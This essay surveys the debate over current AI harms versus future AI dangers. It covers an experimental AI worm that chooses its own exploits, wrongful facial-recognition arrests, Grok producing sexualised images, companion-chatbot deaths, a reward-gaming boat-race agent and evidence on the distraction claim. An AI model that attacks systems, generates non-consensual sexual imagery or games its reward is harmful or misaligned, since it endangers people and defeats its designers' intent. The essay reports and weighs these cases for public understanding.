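# Current AI harms, future AI dangers and the intelligent computer virus

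## What do the two sides disagree about?

Artificial intelligence (AI) already causes harm that people can document. The usual examples of these current harms are wrongful decisions about jobs or benefits, sexual deepfakes (fake images or videos of real people) and fraud. Other dangers, called capability-driven risks, arise only when AI systems gain new abilities, and the most extreme is human extinction.

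People disagree about how current AI harms relate to future dangers. In the everyday version of the argument, one side says that AI is hurting people now, so talk of a future catastrophe is idle. The other replies that an intelligent computer virus, which studies each machine it reaches and works out how to break in, also sounded like science fiction a few years ago and no longer does.

An undated forum post, *Nonsuperintelligent AI threat*, presents the intelligent computer virus as a thought experiment. The virus could read the programs on a computer, see how they handle data from the internet and find a way to take them over. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that they had built something close to this and let it spread through an isolated test network. They concluded that such threats are "no longer theoretical". They had put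 common security flaws in the test network, so their result shows that such a program is possible, but not how well it would spread on other networks.

### Three claims in one sentence

Whether the virus is a good reply to someone who points to present harm depends on what that person meant. They could have meant at least three things, and people switch between these meanings.

The mildest claim is that current AI harms deserve more effort than they get. Someone can believe this and also worry deeply about extinction. A story about an intelligent computer virus has no bearing on this claim.

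A stronger claim is that current harms deserve priority over future dangers. People who make this claim accept that the future dangers may be real, but consider them less urgent or harder to do anything about. They often also make the distraction claim, that attention to future AI dangers takes attention, money or lawmaking away from current harms. The virus matters here only because there is a better case for giving a danger higher priority if it arrives sooner than people expected.

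Another claim is that the existence of current harms shows the future dangers to be unreal. The virus example is meant to refute this claim. Stated outright, it looks odd, because a present harm is no evidence against a future one, and few people write it in that form. More often, writers imply it through their choice of adjective. Nature's June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, closes by contrasting "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" with discussion of "actual risks", a passage that Price and Connelly (2023) quote and attack in *Nature and the Machines*. Using "actual" to mean "present" assumes, without argument, that future risks are not real.

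In *No need to wait for the future*, the Oxford professors Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) come about as close as anyone of standing to dismissing future dangers because of current harms. They warned against "sci-fi" that is "dressed up as science" and contrasted it with bias, misinformation and the environmental cost of computing. But they also gave a separate reason for their doubt, which was that AI is not on a path towards machines that surpass human intelligence, "assuming such a thing is even possible". Their case against the future danger depends entirely on this forecast about technology, which could be right or wrong whatever harm AI does today.

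### The terms behind the virus example

A *language model* is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. ChatGPT is the best-known example. Computer code is a kind of text, so language models can also write software or look for mistakes in it.

A model stores what it has learned in its *weights*, a file of numbers that training adjusts repeatedly to improve the model's output. Anyone with this file and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

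Many companies keep their models' weights private. Customers send requests to the company's machines, and the company can refuse a request or close an account. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download. Users can modify it, and the developer can't oversee what they do with it or take it back. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the skill.

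A language model by itself only produces text. An *agent* is a language model connected to tools that let it carry out many steps with little or no human oversight. It can create files, act on websites, pass work to other agents and change its plan when something fails.

The remaining terms come from computer security and are older than this debate. An *exploit* is a method or piece of code that uses a software flaw to give an outsider access or control. A *patch* is a repair that closes the flaw.

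A *worm* is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine without a person's help. The "intelligent computer virus" is really a worm, but people use the words loosely. Strictly, a virus attaches itself to other files or programs. Guan and colleagues recall WannaCry, a worm that encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017 and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Its makers had chosen in advance how it would break in, so a machine with the right patch was safe.

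An *AI worm* uses a language model to choose how to attack each target, so it can try other flaws after one is closed. If the model is open-weight, as in the experiment by Guan and colleagues, no company can notice the worm's requests and cut them off.

None of this requires a machine that can outthink humanity, a point the forum post makes in its title. This matters for the history because most of the public dispute has been about extinction and superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than people in nearly every field. A person could reject the claims about both and still have reason to worry about a worm.

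### The extinction statement and its critics

The two sides were already arguing before ChatGPT. In 2016 Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, described the fear of superintelligence in the *New York Times* as "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Baum (2016) quoted the line in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and tried to reconcile the two sides on practical grounds. Baum argued that both would benefit from research on how to stop a machine from doing damage while it pursues some other goal, which researchers do not know how to do in general. The problem includes both a drone that kills civilians while hunting terrorists and a superintelligent stock trader that physically attacks people. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh made a similar plea in 2019 for bridging near-term and long-term concerns.

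These efforts did not prevent the clash of 2023. On 28 March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, for at least six months. Three days later, four researchers who had co-written *Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known paper critical of language models, replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but called the harms of AI "real and present" and the letter's "powerful digital minds" imaginary. They blamed longtermism, a school of thought that gives great moral weight to the far future, for the neglect of exploited workers, data theft and the concentration of power. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, said that ignoring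 active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, the text that people usually have in mind when they speak of AI doom. Its signers want the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 names on the day of publication, 30 May. The centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that Meta's leaders had not signed. It also called it crucial to address the harms that people already feel, and in it the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke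 of confronting extinction risk "as we grapple with immediate AI risks". The organisers therefore accepted the mildest of the three claims from the start, although the statement itself does not mention it.

The philosopher Seth Lazar and two co-authors objected the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023). They argued that other AI risks are as important and "much more urgent". They made only this priority claim, and allowed that recent advances had perhaps made a rogue AI more likely. They added that any harm people fear from a rogue AI will probably come earlier from a "rogue human" with AI's help. A criminal who releases an AI worm would fit that description, so these critics may be closer to the people they criticised on the virus than on extinction.

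The replies came over the summer. Price and Connelly, who have both run research centres on such risks at Cambridge, found it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. They also offered a rule from safety engineering, that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. They took no side on whether AI threatens extinction, but objected that the editors of *Nature* could not possibly know that it does not. Their reply is a good answer to the dismissal but a weaker one to the priority claim, because funding work on both problems takes money, even if worrying about both does not.

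Brauner and Chan (2023) helped, as volunteers, to draft the extinction statement and gather signatures for it. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, they wrote that the objection they had heard most often was that the statement distracts from present harm. They replied that present and future harms both arise because nobody knows how to build AI systems that reliably behave as their designers intend, and because competition pushes organisations to deploy systems before checking them properly. They conceded that the two problems sometimes require different work, so there is still some choice to make between them.

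### The turn at Paris

Governments at first sided with those worried about AI's dangers. Britain held an AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and South Korea co-hosted a second in May 2024. France named its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* interprets the new name as a shift from safety to AI adoption. Banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the audience, "I am not here to talk about AI safety." More than 60 governments signed the final declaration, according to Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025).

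Some of those who put current harms first were pleased. *The Paris AI Summit*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, welcomed the shift away from existential threats and towards human rights, sustainability and the future of work. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) called the change "all to the good" for now, but granted that developers must eventually face the larger danger. Its claim that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of a human technician now looks outdated. A year later, in the Singapore document, Bengio and colleagues described developers who use AI to automate major parts of their own safety and oversight work.

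The Paris summit was not a win for the current-harms side, though. European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* records that the American delegation objected to any mention of existential risk or of AI's environmental impact, which is one of the present harms on Mittelstadt and Wachter's list. The United States then refused to sign even the text that the Oxford ethicists liked. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Britain also refused, saying the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance.

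### Who holds both concerns

A month after Paris, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote publicly about a change of mind. In 2019 Carlini went to a dinner at OpenAI as Google's representative to argue that OpenAI's caution about an early language model was unreasonable. The model did no damage, but Carlini (2025) now says in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* that this argument was right for the wrong reasons, since the model was harmless only because it was incompetent.

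Carlini also gives a plausible explanation of why public debate stalls. It shrinks to the single question of whether AI means doom, and three quite different groups answer no. Enthusiasts expect AI to cure diseases and make everyone rich. Sceptics think it will never be capable enough to be dangerous. People who work on responsible AI think today's harms should come first. The three answers sound alike to an outsider, and dangers that are neither present nor apocalyptic, such as large-scale automated cyberattacks, are dismissed along with doom. Carlini would rather place all the risks on one spectrum, ordered by how capable the AI has to be to cause them.

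Researchers in the two camps usually have little contact with each other. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that about 83% of collaborations stay inside either AI safety (the field that studies loss of control and extinction) or AI ethics (the field that studies bias and other present harms). Specialists mostly write with fellow specialists, so the figure by itself indicates distance more than hostility.

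Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked directly for hostility by having a language model score some 3,500 papers on how each deals with the other field. They found that 95.4% did not really engage with it. Only 32 papers tried to discredit the other side, and 59 tried to build common ground. Ethics papers were more often confrontational, while safety papers were more likely to coexist politely or try to bridge the two fields. Research papers are probably the mildest part of the dispute, since so much of it has taken place in open letters and newspapers.

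Several people have moved between the two sides, or never saw a division between them. Atoosa Kasirzadeh signed the extinction statement in 2023 and later co-wrote that study of the divide. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the same-day objection to the statement, was later a senior adviser on *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the scientific assessment that grew out of the British summit. That report deliberately keeps the two subjects apart. Partly to complement a United Nations panel with a wider brief, it covers only risks at the frontier of AI capability and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the 2025 edition had covered. The Singapore document, which also has Bengio on its steering committee, by contrast includes sexual deepfakes, chatbots that encourage vulnerable users in harmful beliefs, cyberattacks and loss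 of control over AI in one research agenda.

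## What is the strongest case for putting current harms first?

The strongest case for putting current harms first begins with the people AI systems have already hurt. Courts and reporters have documented four kinds of injury in some detail: wrongful arrests and benefit decisions, sexual deepfakes, deaths after conversations with companion chatbots, and fraud. The injuries are mostly beyond doubt, but people disagree about how much the AI is to blame.

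### Wrongful arrests and benefit decisions

In July 2025, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting four young children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Police in Fargo, North Dakota, more than 1,000 miles away, wanted her for bank fraud. They had relied on facial recognition software, which compares a picture of a suspect with known faces and lists the closest matches. Lipps says she had never been to North Dakota. Sottile reported for CNN, in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*, that she spent more than five months in jail.

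The Fargo police first defended their safeguards. In March 2026 their chief apologised for mistakes and announced new limits on the software, after learning that the match came from a nearby department's system, not a state database, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). Lipps is now suing the city and a detective for $10 million. Her complaint alleges that police treated the match alone as sufficient grounds for an arrest, according to McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026).

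Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, spent a night in jail on suspicion of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's more than 300 miles from his home. According to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), facial recognition software had listed him among possible matches to grainy security footage, and the officers then "built a case to confirm it". Prosecutors dropped the case within weeks, but Dillon told Good Morning America it took nearly a year to clear his record.

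Dillon is one of 15 people in the United States known to have gone through this, according to ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). The true number is probably higher, since the count includes only cases that became public. Even so, the number is small for a country whose police make millions of arrests a year. But the damage to each person can be large and lasting. One woman lost her job because of her arrest and was still trying to recover five years later, according to ACLU of Georgia's *more than a dozen wrongful arrests*.

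It is less clear how to divide the blame between the software and the people who trusted it. A detective in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, allegedly with no evidence but a face match. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit go ahead, holding that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). No court has yet decided whether the detective is liable.

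The Dutch benefits scandal hurt far more people. The Dutch tax authority used AI risk profiles to look for fraud, wrongly accused families and demanded large repayments. Brauner and Chan note that this pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty. A Dutch parliamentary inquiry in 2020 also criticised ministers, lawmakers and judges for upholding rules under which a small mistake could cost a family its whole allowance.

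### Deepfakes, chatbots and fraud

At the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs, and Grok often did so in public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI, Grok's developer, over fake sexual images of her. That Grok produced such images is not disputed, but the total is less certain because the group extrapolated it from a sample. Responsibility is also in dispute, since X said it would hold users to account for any illegal images they requested.

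Companion chatbots are programs that act as a friend or partner. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with a character on one such service, Character.AI. His mother sued the company, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle her case and several others. The logs of their conversations can't show whether he would have lived without the chatbot, and because of the settlement no court will rule on that.

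The numbers for chatbots are just as hard to interpret. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate doesn't show whether those conversations made them better or worse.

In the best-known AI fraud, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million in early 2024 after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. Arup has confirmed the fraud, but the total cost of AI-assisted fraud is much harder to estimate, because victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI, and some of them would have fallen for an ordinary email.

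### Certainty and feedback

These cases support two arguments about where effort does the most good. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, three academics and a vice president at Google, made both in a 2023 essay for the magazine *Noema*.

AI is already hurting people. Those who put current harms first argue that extinction by a rogue superintelligence is possible but very unlikely, and that forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they reach. Governments can pass only so many laws and researchers can study only so many problems, so on this view the known harms should come first.

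Richards and colleagues compare the opposing view to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the punishment for disbelief would be infinite. If extinction counts as an infinite cost, any probability above zero makes it the most important problem, and evidence about how likely it is stops mattering. They reply that nobody sets priorities this way. A large asteroid could wipe out humanity, yet governments spend relatively little on preventing a strike because it is so improbable.

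This is a good answer to anyone who relies on infinities, but many who warn about AI don't. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026). Someone who believes that estimate can justify alarm without invoking infinities. The asteroid comparison works only if the danger from AI is also very improbable, which is the point in dispute.

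Richards and colleagues support some research on extinction risk and object only to making it a global priority.

The argument from feedback is that people can learn whether a remedy works only by trying it on a harm that is already happening and checking whether the harm falls. Effort spent on current harms is therefore more likely to achieve something. Richards and colleagues give the example of phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money. Organisations already train staff and build software to counter it, and could do the same for manipulation by AI. Richards and colleagues argue that guessing how a superintelligence might manipulate people doesn't lead to any concrete step.

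Brauner and Chan describe a health system that used an algorithm to direct care to the patients who needed it most. The algorithm discriminated against Black patients because it used past spending as a measure of need, and hospitals had spent less on Black patients. Once researchers know this, they can choose a better measure and check whether the gap in care closes.

Feedback can also show that a remedy has failed. Osorio says in his complaint that the Florence police already had a policy of treating a face match only as a lead. If he is right, a written rule was not enough to prevent his arrest, and Fargo should not assume that its new limits will work by themselves.

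But research on future dangers also gets some feedback. Brookings, which puts urgent harms first, describes an AI system that developers trained to collect points in a computer boat race. They expected it to win, but it learned to go round in circles picking up points and never finished. Researchers can study small failures like this now, and Brookings grants that the work might provide clues to larger dangers later. The argument from feedback is therefore strongest against purely speculative work.

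### Who suffers, and who decides?

The argument from justice is that AI harms fall mostly on people with little power, while the people who set priorities for AI are mostly well off and safe from those harms. Left to themselves, those who set priorities will worry about the one AI danger that threatens them too. Fair priorities would correct for this by starting with the people who are already suffering.

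In their reply to the 2023 open letter, Gebru and colleagues wanted a say in decisions about AI for people such as immigrants who face "digital border walls", workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems, artists whose work companies take without payment, and gig workers who struggle to pay their bills. The linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote that reply, and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a similar case in their 2025 book, *The AI Con*. According to Kirkus Reviews, they point out that facial recognition is too likely to pick out people of colour as crime suspects.

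One reply is that the poor may also suffer most from a future disaster. When a worm such as WannaCry disrupts public hospitals, a patient who can't afford private treatment has nowhere else to go. Phillips notes that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has warned that AI poses a systemic risk to banks. If an attack stopped payments for a week, people without savings would probably be the first to run out of food and rent money.

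This reply refutes the idea that concern for the powerless is a reason to ignore future dangers, but it doesn't show that present and future victims have an equal claim to help. If Lipps's allegations are true, the authorities wronged her and owe her compensation, whereas nobody has yet wronged the victims of an attack that may never come. The reply also doesn't resolve the complaint about who decides, because the poor have even more reason to want a say if they stand to lose most from both kinds of harm.

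### Do the warnings serve the industry?

The argument from interest is the most popular of the five in public debate. AI companies gain when people believe that their products are close to godlike. Investors want a share, and politicians treat the companies' founders as experts on how to regulate the technology. The same founders are among those who warn most loudly of catastrophe. On this argument, the public should discount their warnings and look instead at the harms the founders would rather not discuss.

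Timnit Gebru made this charge in an October 2026 interview with Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*. She said that technology leaders market their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" and lobby for self-regulation so that they won't be liable under existing laws. She calls this regulatory capture, which means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The safety standards that President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed at the White House two days before the interview fit the charge, because they were voluntary.

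In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna argue that "boosters", who promise paradise, and "doomers", who predict catastrophe, both exaggerate what the technology can do. They also question whether the doomers are sincere. In a passage that Eye magazine quotes, they write that people who really cared about humanity's future would be fighting to cut carbon emissions, not rushing to build ever larger models that use more energy. Critics on the left often call warnings of AI catastrophe "criti-hype", a word that the technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined in 2021 for criticism that inflates the power of the thing it criticises.

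Brauner and Chan answered the charge in 2023 by pointing out that most signatories of the extinction statement, including themselves, were academics who did not work for industry. Gebru and colleagues would probably not accept this answer, because they had already described academics in the field as "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley". Jacob Coxon is a better example. In September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. The reporter Amrith Ramkumar observed, in a programme carried by the public television station TPT, that Coxon no longer had anything to gain from the regulations Anthropic wanted.

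The fear of extinction by AI is also much older than the AI companies. As Brookings recounts, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965, fifty years before OpenAI existed, that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. That history counts against the science writer Ball's claim, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, that the industry itself imposed the story.

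These replies refute the claim that the warnings are only marketing. Even Richards and colleagues, who want the warnings to stop, accept that most of the researchers behind them are sincere. But the replies don't refute a more careful version of the charge, which Lennard (2026) makes in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. Without guessing what the executives believe, Lennard argues that talk of extinction gives them "a highly convenient way" to avoid the harms that people already know about. Lennard also finds the timing suspicious, since Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk called for a slowdown just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing.

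However, a convenient warning can still be true, and these warnings were not entirely convenient for AI companies. Lennard concedes that AI shares had fallen in the days after the latest warnings. Some people persuaded by the warnings also want laws that no AI company would choose. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban developing superintelligent AI and pause advanced research until the country has strict safety rules.

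Critics of the warnings have interests too. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, also accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, according to Ramkumar. A Google vice president wrote the *Noema* essay with three others. Brookings discloses that Meta is a donor, though it says that donations do not influence its findings. Dismissing every argument made by someone with an interest in the outcome would rule out most arguments on both sides.

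Gebru, Bender and Hanna all held to their position in 2026. In May, Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, mocked a panel Sanders had held on the existential threat of AI. Maréchal, a policy researcher, made the episode's most serious point when she argued that people who compare AI with nuclear weapons forget that nobody talks as if the bombs made their own decisions, and that talk of a runaway machine hides the people who build it and profit from it. Gebru made the case again in November, on a podcast by Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*.

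Other writers on the left have come to take future AI dangers more seriously. Phillips, in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, recalls that the boy who cried wolf was eventually right. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in *The Nation*, Futrelle (2026) calls for both fear and aggressive regulation.

### How many steps lie between today and extinction?

Finally, sceptics argue that extinction by AI would require a series of steps, none of which has happened and several of which may never happen. Each step would be visible in advance, so people would have time to respond. Sceptics would therefore work on present harms now and turn to the larger danger if the steps begin to occur.

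Richards and colleagues work this out in the most detail, in steps they call "checkpoints". They first assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence is possible. In the past, they say, one species has wiped out another by competing for resources, by hunting or by changing the environment. AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply it with energy, chips and cables. It could do without people only if machines ran every mine, power plant, chip factory and shipping route by themselves. It could kill large numbers of people only if someone gave it control of weapons of mass destruction. Its effect on the climate depends on how many data centres people choose to build.

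They also consider the objection that a superintelligence could persuade people to do these things for it. They answer that work on today's scams and false information is also the best preparation for that danger.

Checkpoints help only if somebody is willing to stop at them. Brauner and Chan expect competition to push organisations to replace expensive human workers with AI, until AI systems could control much of the economy and the armed forces. On this view, companies and governments would pass the checkpoints on purpose, because passing each one would look profitable or useful at the time.

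Brookings doubted an earlier step, the arrival of AI with general human-level intelligence. In July 2025 it cited a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce such a system. It also argued that progress had slowed since 2023, and concluded there was "plenty of time". The slowdown did not last, so this part of the case is now much weaker. Bender and Hanna's scepticism has a similar problem. In 2026 they still described AI agents as machines that extrude text and take "random actions" through other software. A hostile review, *"The AI Con" Con*, objects that their book's picture of AI was fair in 2020 but is now out of date.

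A sceptic doesn't have to hold such a low opinion of the technology. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long criticised the industry's claims. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he rejects the prediction that humanity might be gone by 2030 and says that constant attention to such "fantasies" has made matters worse. But he accepts that AI poses many real risks and that some of what Coxon said is true.

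The checkpoints do little to rule out an AI worm, which needs no robots, mines or weapons. Richards and colleagues list cybersecurity among the current concerns that talk of extinction might push aside, so by their own reasoning, defending computers against such a worm is part of the work that should come first.

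## Do the two concerns compete for attention, money and law?

People who say that concern about future AI dangers distracts from current harms may mean that it makes the public worry less about people AI already harms, that it draws money and researchers away from work on current harms, or that it leads lawmakers to neglect those harms. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a voter can worry about two problems at once more easily than a parliament can find time to address both.

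The claim is still popular. _What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?_ (2026), for example, argues that when the public debates whether a hypothetical AI might escape human control, it neglects questions about who owns data, holds power and receives the economic gains.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) shows that cause and effect are hard to separate here. Investment in AI and talk of extinction both grew after ChatGPT appeared. ChatGPT may have attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed may have alarmed people. That explanation is simpler than supposing that the talk led to the investment. Similarly, growth in work on current harms would not disprove the claim that talk of extinction distracts from them, because that work might have grown faster without such talk.

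### Public attention

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people worry less about current harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate dangers, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would not vary with the subject.

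Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how reading about catastrophe changed the ratings. The last column gives the adjusted p-value, which is roughly the probability of seeing a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for testing many hypotheses at once. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

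| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
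| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

If warnings of catastrophe distracted people, the ratings of immediate harm should have fallen. Six of the seven rose, although only one rise was statistically significant. The impact rating in the second study fell by 0.42 points, narrowly missing significance. A repeat of that fall would have supported the distraction claim, but the same rating rose slightly in the larger third study. People in the third study also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than an existential catastrophe, whatever they had read.

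The experiments have two important limits. Participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the distraction claim is about years of news coverage. Participants could also rate both dangers highly, whereas newspaper editors have to choose what goes on the front page. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes described the result more carefully than the study's title does, saying that talk of distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly concludes that the study is evidence against distraction in individual minds but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

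Arvind Narayanan, who had co-written the objection to the extinction statement on the day it came out, responded publicly to the study. He said that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year before the study appeared.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to choose which messages about AI would move them to act, for instance by signing a petition. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. The 18 messages covered jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Extinction ranked last of the six topics overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

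Each theme had only three messages, so their wording could have affected the scores a lot. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, scored so badly that it lowered the score for the whole mental health theme. Still, the low score for extinction is striking because the researchers want laws against catastrophic AI risk. They concluded that campaigners for such laws should talk about jobs and children.

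Google searches fit this result. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" peaked around the extinction statement of May 2023, but started from a very low level. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. Earlier search data also give little support to the distraction claim. Search interest in algorithmic bias and AI ethics was higher in the months after the extinction warnings of spring 2023 than in the months before. Searches about copyright were slightly lower when searches about extinction were higher, but other events could explain that.

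So the public has probably not been distracted from current harms, and warnings of extinction have struggled to hold its attention at all.

### Money and researchers

Funding for AI safety has grown sharply. The field's largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

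Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists estimates for 13 funders that add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals may count some money twice, because some funders give to each other, and several of the 2026 figures are plans.

Spending on current harms is harder to add up, because much of the work happens in civil rights groups, unions and universities that may not count it as AI work. In one large commitment, Humanity AI, ten American foundations promised $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation, one of the ten. That averages $100 million a year, spread across democracy, education, culture, labour and security. The foundations will spend part of it through their own programmes and part through a shared fund, which announced its first grants, worth just over $18 million, in May 2026 (Mellon Foundation, *Humanity AI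 Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, 2026). By comparison, Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, to a new research organisation called Resolution, was $160 million.

The large difference in size doesn't show that one cause took money from the other. None of the ten foundations in Humanity AI is among Manifund's 13 funders, so the donors are mostly separate. Coefficient Giving does have to choose between AI safety and its other causes, but the main ones are global health and farm animal welfare, and it is increasing spending on those too.

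Grants to some groups also grew after the extinction warnings. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, warned in October 2023 that prioritising hypothetical harms shifts resources away from existing ones. Two months earlier, the Ford Foundation had given her organisation $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $0.57 million over five years. One organisation's grants can't show whether resources shifted overall, and Buolamwini may have been thinking of larger sums that never arrived.

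Competition could still develop as new donors decide what to support, and Coefficient Giving expects a wave of new philanthropic money. Some of that money may serve both concerns. The OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expects to give $250 million in 2026, has one programme covering both AI's effects on young people and protection against cyberattacks. The MacArthur Foundation has given $2 million to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, for its work on AI and national security.

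Researchers are also scarce. By rough estimates, 400 people worked full time on AI safety in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to identify safety and ethics papers among 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Between 2020 and 2025, safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282, overtaking ethics papers, which rose from 318 to 1,213.

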